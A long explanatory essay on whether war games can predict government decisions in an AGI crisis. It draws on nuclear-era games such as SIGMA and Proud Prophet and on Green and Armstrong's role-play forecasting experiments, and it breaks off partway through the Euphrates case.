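# What war games can and cannot show about government behavior in an AGI crisis

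## What is an AGI crisis exercise, and what would count as predicting a government?

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and then face consequences that rules or judges determine. The method grew out of *Kriegsspiel*, a map exercise that the Prussian army used to train officers. Designers now also apply it to trade disputes, banking crises and cyber conflict, as Curry (2020) notes in *Professional Wargaming*. More recently, they have applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though exercises define the term differently. An AGI crisis is a period of acute danger in which governments must act on a real or suspected leap in AI capability. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations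 of such crises. Governments also take part. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

### An invented session

Twelve people sit around a table in Washington. Most are former officials, two work for an AI company, and one is an academic who studies China. Each has a card naming an office (secretary of state, secretary of defense, director of national intelligence) and has agreed to role-play, which means deciding as the holder of that office would. Together they represent the principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise a head of government directly or decide with them. The facilitator, who runs the session, plays the national security advisor and hands out a one-page intelligence assessment. According to the assessment,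 a laboratory in a rival state has an AI system that already does most of the work of designing its successor, and analysts expect with moderate confidence that runaway self-improvement will begin within four months. The group has two hours to agree on a recommendation to the president.

The players begin to argue about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Some think it would last weeks or months and fear that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They want a cyberattack on its data centres. Others expect takeoff to last years and would rather phone the rival. After an hour the facilitator hands out a second document, which reports that the story has leaked and the rival denies everything. The group ends by recommending a private offer of mutual inspection, with a cyber operation in reserve. The facilitator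 announces that the rival agrees to talk but stalls over access. In making that announcement, the facilitator is adjudicating, which means deciding what follows from the players' moves, whether by rules, dice or judgment.

The story is made up, but it follows the format of RAND's exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes participants working through an acute crisis with a simulated national security advisor as facilitator. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council and recommended a US response. Rich Girven of RAND says the exercises usually last two hours.

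A session like this is a tabletop exercise, a discussion usually lasting a few hours in which players respond to a scenario that the facilitator reveals in stages. Designers call each planned piece of news an inject. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which participants recommend a response after every inject and state what evidence would change their minds.

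Professionals disagree about whether a discussion of this kind is a war game. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses the designer Peter Perla's definition, which requires that events in the game shape the players' decisions and vice versa. Rubel, who chaired the Wargaming Department at the US Naval War College, holds that no game took place if the only data from an event are what the participants said. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". The invented session only just counts as a game, since the players never had to deal with the stalling rival. Without the facilitator's last ruling, it would have produced only the considered opinion of twelve informed people, which has the same value as an expert panel.

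### Three grades of claim

Suppose a policy paper cites the session as a sign of what the US government would do. The citation could mean any of three things, which need very different amounts of evidence.

| Grade | The claim | Example from the invented session |
|---|---|---|
| One: possibility | A government could make this move | A US cabinet might offer its rival mutual inspection |
| Two: comparison | The move becomes more likely when a condition changes | A cabinet that expects a slow takeoff is readier to offer inspection than one that expects a fast takeoff |
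| Three: forecast | A government will make the move with a stated probability | Given such an assessment, Washington will offer inspection with a probability of 60% |

A possibility claim can rest on a single run, meaning one group playing the exercise once. If competent people who take the exercise seriously arrive at the offer, then it is thinkable, and somebody should work out what it would involve. The claim still needs to be checked outside the game, because players sometimes order things that a real cabinet lacks the legal authority or the means to do. A run also can't rule a move out, since a government may still make a move that no player made.

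A case in Rubel's article suggests that grade one can be valuable. Before the attack on Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet war-gamed the operation. The question came up of what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during their raid on the island. The planners seem to have ignored it, because their plan assumed surprise and they had no time to write another. Rubel thinks the question should at least have led them to search that sector more thoroughly, and they could have sent out more scout planes without knowing the probability of an ambush.

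Comparison claims require an experimental war game, which takes more than one run. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) describe the method in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*. Designers randomly assign players to two sets of games, change one condition while holding everything else constant, and compare the results. In the invented session, half the groups would read that runaway improvement is four months away, and the other half that it is four years away. This design strengthens internal validity, the degree to which a difference in results comes from what the designers varied and nothing else. Goldblum and Reddie argue that without the second set of games, observers cannot tell whether the condition they care about produced the outcome. The experiment also needs enough groups. If eight of ten groups offered inspection under one condition and three of ten under the other, the effect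 would look strong, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred even if the condition made no difference.

A forecast needs all of this and two more things. The first is external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the exercise. The frequency of a choice in a set of games can be used as the probability that a government will make it only if the players, their information and the pressures on them are close enough to the real ones. One reason for optimism is Volko Ruhnke's observation, in writing about games as models of conflict, that "humans tend to make good simulators of humans", an advantage that purely statistical or computational models lack. But simulating people in general is easier than simulating a particular cabinet in a particular week.

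The other requirement is a track record. We can check a weather forecaster's 60% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the days given that forecast. Nobody can do that for AGI games, and the samples are also small. The Robot Insurgency report covers four runs. If three of four groups had made the same recommendation, and the groups were a random sample of the right kind of people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 19% to 99%. Forty runs with the same proportion would narrow it to about 59% to 87%, but the interval would still describe how often players make that recommendation, not how often governments would act on it.

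When professionals call a war game valid, they may not mean that it predicts what a government would do. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports a working definition from a group of experienced military gamers. It requires that the sponsor's objectives suit gaming and drive the design, that play follow the design, that the reporting be honest and complete, and that the sponsor accept the game as valid. The group called these conditions necessary but insufficient, and rightly, since a game could meet all four even if its players behaved unlike any real government. Elsewhere the group asked that players reliably represent the tastes and beliefs of the people they play, which is much closer to what a forecast requires.

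### What kind of knowledge a game yields

Rubel's article is the fullest attempt to say what people can learn from a game. It starts from a scale by John Hanley, who sorted problems by what the decision-maker does not know. At the easy end, the decision-maker knows everything important and engineers can compute the answer. In statistical indeterminacy, the starting conditions are uncertain but their odds are known, as with a submarine's position in a stretch of ocean. In stochastic indeterminacy, actions have chance results. In strategic indeterminacy, two or more players choose independently, and the outcome depends on all their choices. Structural indeterminacy is at the far end, where people understand important elements so poorly that they cannot put the problem in any of the other forms. Hanley's examples include the time available to respond and the decision-makers' beliefs and values.

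The invented AGI crisis includes every kind of uncertainty on the scale. The players do not know how advanced the rival's system is, whether a cyberattack would work, or how the rival would respond to an offer. The deeper, structural uncertainty is whether AI that improves itself would speed up or stall, so nobody knows how much time the cabinet has.

Hanley and Rubel see this as the reason to play games, because a loosely structured tool can be used on problems that more tightly structured tools can't handle. But games produce only what Rubel calls "indicative" knowledge, which at best can indicate the possibilities of a situation and some potential links between cause and effect. In terms of the three grades, a game can support possibility claims and suggest comparison claims to test, but it can't support forecasts. Rubel writes that a war game "can never be truly predictive".

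He goes beyond the disclaimer and argues that knowledge is valid when it helps someone solve a problem, which it can do only if they can learn something from it about what their choices will lead to. To that extent, valid knowledge is predictive. This helps correct a claim that practitioners often repeat. The Hoover Institution, for example, holds that war games do not predict what will happen but "can tell us why and how one outcome or another occurred". Why an outcome occurred is a causal question, and by Goldblum and Reddie's argument, a single run without a comparison cannot settle it. An official who changes a policy because of what happened in a game has made a prediction, even if the game came with a disclaimer that it does not predict.

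Some findings from games are not subject to this uncertainty. In a homeland security game that Rubel mentions, a state emergency agency learned a fact about procedure, that it had to request federal help formally and could not just wait for it to arrive. An AGI exercise could similarly reveal that none of the participants know who has the authority to order a data centre to shut down, and that finding would hold however plausible the scenario was.

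What an outcome can show depends on how the game is adjudicated. In a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules turn moves into results, and if the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work backward from the outcome to look for its causes. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide the results, and Rubel points out that they may reason backward from the situation the sponsor needs for the next round. He argues that free assessment helps people discover relationships and find defects in plans but cannot show who would win. The rival in the invented session stalled because the facilitator thought a rival would, or wanted a livelier discussion, so the stalling is no better evidence about rivals than the facilitator's opinion.

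Even with strict rules, a single play of a game is not reliable evidence of what is likely to happen. Rubel recalls a board game in which a small fleet crushed a larger one by winning five dice rolls in a row, each with a one-in-five chance. The odds against this were about three thousand to one. Over a thousand games, such a result would barely affect the overall pattern, but here it was the only result.

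Rubel also distrusts pooling many games and counting how often a finding recurs. He describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it emerged across different games. The organisation mostly collected the remarks of senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend game after game, so one person's view could look like a pattern. The games also had different aims. For example, umpires might sink a ship in one game to test its defences and in another only to see how the staff reported the loss. Rubel advises collecting what can be learned about the problem from each game and ignoring how many times something happened. He does accept the output of simple games designed to be run repeatedly as valid statistical data, which puts him closer to Goldblum and Reddie than their tone suggests.

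### Four purposes, and the ones that bear on prediction

Elizabeth Bartels, a researcher and game designer at RAND, sorted policy games by purpose in her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*. System exploration games show how players understand a problem, including who matters in it and what depends on what. Alternative conditions games show how decisions change with circumstances. In innovation games, players come up with new options. Evaluation games test how well a plan or strategy holds up under stress.

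Of the four purposes, studying alternative conditions is closest to prediction, because it resembles a comparison claim and can support one with random assignment and enough runs. System exploration and innovation produce possibilities. Evaluation produces a verdict on a plan, but that verdict depends on the opponent's moves and the umpires' rulings being about right, so an evaluation game needs a prediction of behaviour as an input. None of the four purposes is to estimate how likely a government is to take a given action.

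The invented session explored a system and, with its inspection offer, also innovated a little. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often confuse exploratory games like this one with analytical games. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) made a similar point about computer models, saying that those that consolidate knowledge to predict a system's behaviour are often confused with computational experiments that help people reason under deep uncertainty. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) applies the distinction to policy simulations with AI agents, and argues that their deepest use is exploration, which can change how the user understands the problem itself. RAND describes its own AGI games as tools to "anticipate risks, test strategies, and inform responsive policies", which covers both purposes. Anticipating a risk requires only a claim that something could happen,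 whereas testing a strategy means evaluating it, and the result depends on everything the designers assumed about the other side.

### Why AGI makes the question hard to avoid

Analysts can study how governments have responded to sanctions or border clashes. No government has yet had to respond to a rival's runaway AI, so analysts use games in place of historical data. Goldblum and Reddie describe the same problem for several questions about new weapons.

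Early war games could draw on more relevant experience than an AGI exercise can. The Prussian rule books, as Curry recounts, were based on extensive study of what were then recent battles. When a freer version dropped many of the rules around 1870, it relied on umpires who had seen combat. The designers of an AGI exercise have no past takeoff from which to write rules, and its facilitator has never watched a cabinet deal with one.

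The record is mixed even when there is a great deal of experience to draw on. The US Naval War College gamed a war with Japan throughout the 1920s and 1930s. In war gaming's most famous testimonial, Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war that followed, later told the college that nothing in it had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. But Curry compared the college's 1936 rules with the actual war and found large gaps. The rules anticipated a decisive daylight battle between capital ships, with aircraft in a minor role, whereas air power dominated the real fighting and most of the gunnery actions took place at night. Curry adds that rules also have to cover unlikely engagements, so they are an imperfect guide to what the officers played. Nimitz explained his lack of surprise by saying that "so many people" had gamed the war "in so many different ways", which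 is praise for the range of possibilities the games covered. Officers who have played out nearly every course a war could take will seldom be surprised, but they may still have had no idea beforehand which course it would take.

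## How well did nuclear war games anticipate what leaders did?

AGI exercises are too new to have a track record. Their closest precedent is nuclear war games, which go back seventy years. Players in those games had to imagine how governments would use a technology with almost no history, and they rehearsed decisions that only a few top leaders would make. In some cases, historians can compare the games with what the same governments later did.

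### Two Cold War Games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes two rival games that RAND researchers built in the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game. Mathematicians built the first in 1954. Olaf Helmer, one of its designers, believed that if players imitated foreign governments closely enough, analysts could use the outcome to predict the consequences of an American strategy. He wanted the rules to leave no room for intuition during play. The players jointly ran nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, and a table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance. In the table's first category, the target lost half its capital and 30% of its people and armed forces.

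The players used nuclear weapons readily. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running the Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two simulated years and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and built their own. Specialists on each region played members of its governments and could try anything the referees thought reasonable for that country. The referees carried moves between teams in secret and sometimes leaked them, while a "Committee on Nature" introduced famines, deaths of important people and other events outside any government's control. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior diplomats joined the last one, and the thirteen team members worked on it almost full time for a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon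 in any round. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, remembered "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom turned out to be as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

While working through NATO's troubles, these players also identified conditions under which Washington might offer its European allies a share in nuclear weapons. Later, in December 1957, NATO's leaders agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe. The players' idea was a sound possibility claim, the first of the three grades, although people outside RAND may have had the same idea without a game.

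The social scientists' game matched history on nuclear use, but the mathematicians' game didn't. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel how serious their decisions were. That may be right, but the two games also differed in their players, rules, length and secrecy, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered. The article acknowledges that the mathematicians' players may just have been testing the limits. The social scientists' American team was also allowed to follow whatever strategy it thought best, while the other teams had to act as they judged their governments would. The American team's restraint was therefore only partly a forecast of American policy.

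### Berlin, 1961

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books on threats and bargaining shaped American strategy, ran games on the Berlin crisis for the Kennedy administration in September 1961, a few weeks after East Germany began building the Wall. Officials and consultants played the American and Soviet sides in a confrontation over access to West Berlin. The teams were hard to push into a fight because both kept looking for a way out. That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin checkpoint for most of a day and then withdrew.

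Breeze (2025), in *The Art of War(games)*, lists the Berlin games among his examples of good war gaming. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games, gave them their best-known endorsement. Ludvik (2019) reports in *Article Review 120* that McNaughton said during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik takes this as a sign that such games are realistic enough to learn from. The remark is good evidence that the games felt like a crisis to someone who had experienced both. But McNaughton was comparing the experience of a game about Berlin with a real confrontation over Cuba, not checking a forecast against an outcome.

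### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. The argument for bombing, known as the Rostow thesis after the official Walt Rostow, was that a state backing an insurgency would stop once limited force convinced it that worse would follow. The Pentagon examined this idea in SIGMA, a series of ten games on Southeast Asia that it ran between 1962 and 1967.

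The first of the two 1964 games took place on 6–9 April. According to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, it had three teams of about fifteen players, who made two moves, and the control team judged the results without fixed rules. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third China. The September game had no Chinese team. The players in the series were very senior and included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, John McCone, the director of the CIA, and Generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

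Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, described a game played in late summer 1964, based on an account by Robert H. Johnson, the State Department official who headed the wider study. Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which responded to American bombing by sending more troops into the South. When the game ended, the American team was still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

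*To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion of the series, contains enough detail to compare the games with later events.

| In the SIGMA games | In reality |
|---|---|
| A major US bombing campaign begins in early spring 1965 | Operation Rolling Thunder began on 2 March 1965 |
| US Marines land at Da Nang on 26 February 1965 | They landed on 8 March 1965 |
| Hanoi responds to bombing by sending more troops south | By late 1965, US intelligence found North Vietnamese troops flooding into the South |
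| The US deploys more than 500,000 troops and meets mass protest at home | Both happened |
| Ho Chi Minh flies to New York in July 1964 and impresses the United Nations | He never went |

The last row, which comes from the scenario that the control team gave the players, is the kind of miss that people leave out when they retell a successful game. The dates in the first two rows may be the least impressive part, uncanny as they look. Jacob Ganz, who presented them at the Hoover Institution, did not say whether the players chose them or the control team wrote them into the scenario. Some of the people in the game also worked on the real plans, so a date could have come from an existing document.

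The game's forecast that Hanoi would refuse to give in is much stronger evidence, because it contradicted the theory behind the policy and came true within a year. According to War on the Rocks, the series also produced the same discouraging results repeatedly, despite changes in the scenario and the rules. Still, it's unclear how much gaming contributed to this success. Robert Johnson's committee had doubted from the start that bombing would work, and Wheeler's play reinforced the doubt. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's war gaming programme, thinks that some of the North Vietnam team drew on a RAND study of Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which had found the enemy highly motivated. By another panellist's account, however, RAND presented that study to the Pentagon after the Tonkin Gulf incidents of August 1964, so its finished findings came too late for the April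 game. In either case, the forecast depended on people who understood the adversary, and a panel of the same people might have made it without a game.

SIGMA also did little to test an important alternative, the immediate heavy bombing that the Joint Chiefs wanted. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover audience that the games mostly dealt with graduated pressure. He thinks the intense bombing of 1972 came closest to settling which approach worked better. Other historians would dispute his reading of 1972, but he is right that games about gradual bombing could not show what sudden bombing would do.

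The American team's behaviour is at least as relevant as Hanoi's to the question of what governments do. Its members kept bombing even though the bombing was failing, as the real administration later did. Conditions for forecasting were about as favourable as they could be, because several players held the offices that would shape the decision, the decision was only months away, and the option was already under discussion.

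Neither the games nor Robert Johnson's report changed the policy. McGeorge Bundy found the games' results too pessimistic. Johnson said policymakers read his report but felt they had no alternative, since they expected a negotiated settlement to end in a communist takeover, and his own committee had no better strategy to offer. Schneider suspects the games served to keep the Joint Chiefs busy. She cites William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also an official, who later described the planning of spring 1964 as an emotional "safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. The 1965 game began on 26 July, after the president had largely made up his mind, and senior officials cut the final briefing from a few hours to thirty minutes.

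### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet was far larger, with several hundred players. In War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, Frank Jones of the US Army War College reconstructs it from two participants' recollections, a newspaper article and what the Pentagon has released. Schelling supplied the idea and directed the control team. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the American side's final decisions through stand-ins. They kept their role secret because Weinberger feared that players who knew of his involvement would act differently and that a leak would alarm Moscow.

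The American side had to follow NATO's existing doctrine and a modified version of the real US plan for nuclear war. Defense officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet Union, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. Soviet and allied armies then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO airfields. When the invading armies began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides moved on to larger weapons against ports and bridges, and then to strategic weapons against military targets, which also hit cities. They explained themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, NATO's doctrine called for a general nuclear response, and Weinberger ordered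 it. The simulated death toll was half a billion.

According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey dropped several strategic ideas because of it, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. They had assumed that a limited nuclear strike would make the Soviets stop and accept a ceasefire, but the Soviet team hit back. Jones takes this as a sign that the American players misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But the Soviet team was made up of American analysts, so the game showed that American experts disagreed about how Moscow would behave, which was worth knowing before a war, but not how the Soviets would actually behave.

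The result is best read as a test of a plan, which makes Proud Prophet an evaluation game in Bartels's classification. It showed that if leaders on both sides carried out their doctrines as written, they could end up in a general war that neither side wanted. A single run by players ordered to apply the doctrine provides little evidence about whether real leaders would have kept following it after the first nuclear shells landed.

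### Pauly's twenty-six games

A collection of games should be more informative than one famous case. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines declassified records of twenty-six political-military games, held from 1958 to 1972, in which senior US officials took part. The games belong to the tradition that RAND's social scientists started, and they include one of the SIGMA games of 1964.

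Players used nuclear weapons in two of the twenty-six games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, they did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and participants regretted it afterwards. Boredom or detachment alone does not explain the other players' caution. In a survey of 77 participants in games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 65% described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense".

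The records also contain the players' explanations, which Pauly sorted by type. Fear of retaliation or escalation, which he calls deterrence, came up in twelve games. Practicality, meaning that nuclear weapons would not work or that conventional ones would work better, came up in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. Ethical arguments came up in only three, and concern about setting a precedent in one. In a game called DETEX, the designers had tried to make small tactical weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

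Ludvik admires Pauly's study, but one of his objections is that it describes the scenarios in too little detail. The online appendix describes a game called POLEX I only as a "Poland crisis". The absence of nuclear use in that game could be evidence of restraint if the crisis had started a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but not if it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO's forces stayed out, because nobody would have expected nuclear use in such a crisis.

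Ludvik also questions roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions. In EPSILON 72, for instance, players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action before them, then added that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly counted this as deterrence, but Ludvik thinks it could equally be counted as practicality. The totals are small, so they are sensitive to such choices. Ludvik's own count of games with ethical arguments is inconsistent, with three on one page and two on another.

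Ludvik's remaining objection is about why players held back. Deterrence was the only reason given in five games, and practicality was the only one in the first SIGMA game of 1964. Reputation, precedent and ethics never appeared alone, so the records cannot show that any of them would have been enough to restrain players. He nevertheless accepts Pauly's findings that senior players seldom spoke as if nuclear use were morally forbidden, and that they were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

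The real debate over using nuclear weapons in Vietnam can be compared with the simulated ones. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* finds that high-level officials discussed using nuclear weapons before the first major troop deployments in March 1965, and occasionally until 1972. Military and political leaders thought tactical nuclear weapons would be useful if the war expanded, and some reputable advisers recommended using them or threatening to. Both the officials and the war-game players of those years had the option of using nuclear weapons and mostly declined it. This is probably the best evidence that the games captured something true about American leaders.

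### Why the record is hard to score

When players and governments both show restraint, their agreement is weaker evidence that war games predict government behavior than it seems. Anyone who had forecast "no nuclear use" every January since 1946 would have been right every time without knowing anything about governments. We could credit war games with predictive skill only if they did better than this forecast, which has been impossible so far because no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

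There are also few games and few real crises to compare. If Pauly's twenty-six games were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of nuclear use would run from about 1% to 25%. *Historical Case Study*, by Bennett, identifies only twelve real cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated it or might have considered it. Suppose that eleven of them came after 1945, and that each carried the same chance of nuclear use as Pauly's games, two in twenty-six. Leaders would still have avoided using nuclear weapons in all eleven about 41% of the time. If the chance in each case were one in five, they would have done so about 9% of the time. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is therefore consistent with a wide range of forecasts, including some alarming ones.

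Most scenarios never happened, so events could not test the games' results. SIGMA was an exception. Within a year, the government adopted the policy its players had worked on, against the adversary the game named, and their expectations about Hanoi turned out to be right. Proud Prophet's result depended on a Soviet attack on West Germany that never came, so the peaceful end of the Cold War neither supports nor refutes it. If Weinberger did abandon early nuclear use because of the game, he also removed one of the conditions that had produced its result, which made that result harder to test.

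Non-nuclear war games can be checked against real events when those events follow soon after. Breeze recounts an exercise in April 1914 in which Russian officers rehearsed an invasion of East Prussia. The officers playing Germany held off one Russian army with a small force and destroyed the other. Four months later, Russia invaded with what looked like the same plan, and the Germans defeated it in the same way at Tannenberg.

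The record is also distorted by which games were preserved and which are remembered. Researchers can study only the games that officials wrote up, archivists kept and governments released. The Pentagon has released the Proud Prophet report with heavy redactions and without the findings. Hoover's researchers have looked for a film of SIGMA's final briefing in 1965 but haven't found one. RAND recorded the full two weeks of the mathematicians' game in 1954 but no longer had a machine that could play the recordings. SIGMA, in which Hanoi stood firm, became famous because the Vietnam War went badly. If Hanoi had backed down in 1965, few people would now remember the game.

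Commentators can also choose the game that suits their argument. *Politically Unthinkable*, a 2024 article, examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenario writers should include the political obstacles that leaders face in real crises. That question makes sense for Proud Prophet and the mathematicians at RAND, but nuclear use was rare in Pauly's collection. Because some games end in restraint and others in catastrophe, commentators can always find one that matched events afterwards, unless someone has said in advance which kind of game to believe. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by using experimental nuclear games.

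### Levine and Schelling on what a crisis game teaches

People at RAND argued about these problems while the games were going on. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine thought the issues were still relevant 27 years later, and RAND published the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

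Levine accepted that a game educates its players, but he doubted that analysts could use events in a game as evidence about real crises. Schelling defended the method, largely because an analyst working alone, however careful, can't list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent with different aims and information will think of some of them, and will also misread messages that seemed clear to their author.

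The nuclear record offers some support to both Schelling and Levine. Proud Prophet's official report noted that signals which one side believed "simple and clear" were hard for the other side to understand, "even in a game". That supports Schelling, because an analyst who writes both sides' moves always knows what each signal means. The two Cold War Games support Levine. Two clever groups at the same institution modelled the same rivalry, and one kept the peace while the other opened with hydrogen bombs. Someone who had seen only one of the games could have left with a vivid but mistaken sense of how nuclear crises go.

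The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Schelling's argument requires only that games show what could happen, and Levine's objection applies when someone treats that possibility as a forecast. RAND's researchers were also trying to close the gap between the two. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three gaming experiments to compare decisions and the escalation of violence in games with those in real crises. They had real superpower crises for the comparison, which researchers studying an AGI crisis do not.

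### What the nuclear players could take for granted

Nuclear players also had an advantage that AGI exercises lack, because they knew what the weapons did. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes how President Truman, having learned from Hiroshima and Nagasaki how terrible the effects were, set up the system of presidential control over nuclear use that still exists. Analysts could even estimate a weapon's effects before it was built. When the hydrogen bomb was still theoretical, Jim Lipp of RAND calculated that using one in Europe would kill nearly two million people, even in the best of circumstances. Players who disagreed about whether Moscow would retaliate could therefore take it for granted that the bomb would work.

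They also had standing war plans. The American side in Proud Prophet could look up what NATO's doctrine prescribed once direct defence had failed, and officials practised the procedures in other exercises. In March 1983 the NATO exercise Wintex-Cimex 83 ran from a simulated mobilisation to the approval of requests for nuclear release, according to the National Security Archive. Afterwards a Pentagon representative asked for higher-level players from Washington. That November, in Able Archer 83, NATO practised the wartime release of nuclear weapons. Officials were still rehearsing such choices in 2016, when the White House held a game about Russian nuclear use.

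The structure of Cold War crises also made them easier to simulate. *Crisis Games and RAND* observes that they had two main adversaries, so a control team could play every other country, and that the danger and short deadlines ensured the highest-level leaders would take charge. An AGI crisis would also involve the companies that own the systems, and those companies might know more about the systems than either government does.

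The twelve players in the fictional Washington session could not look up what the rival's system would be able to do. They had no doctrine prescribing the next step and no procedure that any of them had practised.

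## Has role-play forecast real decisions in controlled tests?

Most of the crises in nuclear war games never happened, so nobody can check the players' decisions against real ones. Researchers can make that check with smaller conflicts that have already ended. They disguise the dispute, have many groups act it out, and count how often the groups reach the real outcome. J. Scott Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reviews the early tests of this kind, many of which he ran at the Wharton School in Philadelphia. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, extended them in New Zealand. Their experiments are the best evidence that role-play can predict what people will do, and Armstrong is willing to make the third grade of claim, the forecast. If management's offer leads to a strike in four sessions out of five, he would put the chance of a strike at 80%.

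### Eight disguised conflicts

Green's first study compared three ways of forecasting six real conflicts. The 933 people who played roles, most of them students, made 158 forecasts. Another 290 people read about a conflict and used their own judgment to make 207 forecasts. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, who study conflict with mathematical models, and 21 of them made 99 forecasts. All three groups chose from the same list of possible decisions, and Green excluded answers from people who correctly identified the conflict.

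Each role-player read one role and then a short description of the dispute. They met the other parties and improvised in character, usually for up to an hour. They then recorded their forecast, which was the decision their group had made or, if time had run out, the one they thought it would have made. Role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgment. Picking from the lists at random would have scored 27%.

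Critics suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three cases of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. He also dropped one of the original six, a drug company's board meeting, because no opponent took part. The table gives the share of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

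| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to win state support | 17% | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) |
| A telephone company bids for a smaller one | 25% | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) |
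| A steel company's managers argue over new plants | 33% | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) |
| Average | 28% | 31% (354) | 31% (101) | 62% (105) |

Role-play beat the game theorists in every row. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen once in 256 times. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict practitioners how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses favored the game theorists, at 50% to the role-players' 40%.

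Pooling the groups improved the results further. The role-players' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. But groups that play the same conflict work from the same description, so the sample for judging the method is eight conflicts, not 105 forecasts. With seven of eight correct, the 95% confidence interval for the method's accuracy runs from about 47% to almost 100%. Eight cases are also too few to show whether Armstrong's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time.

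### The Euphrates, 1975

Only one of the eight conflicts was between states. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, reducing the flow of water into Iraq, which depended almost completely on the river. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union. Their troops massed on the border, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia then called the two sides together to look for a peaceful solution.

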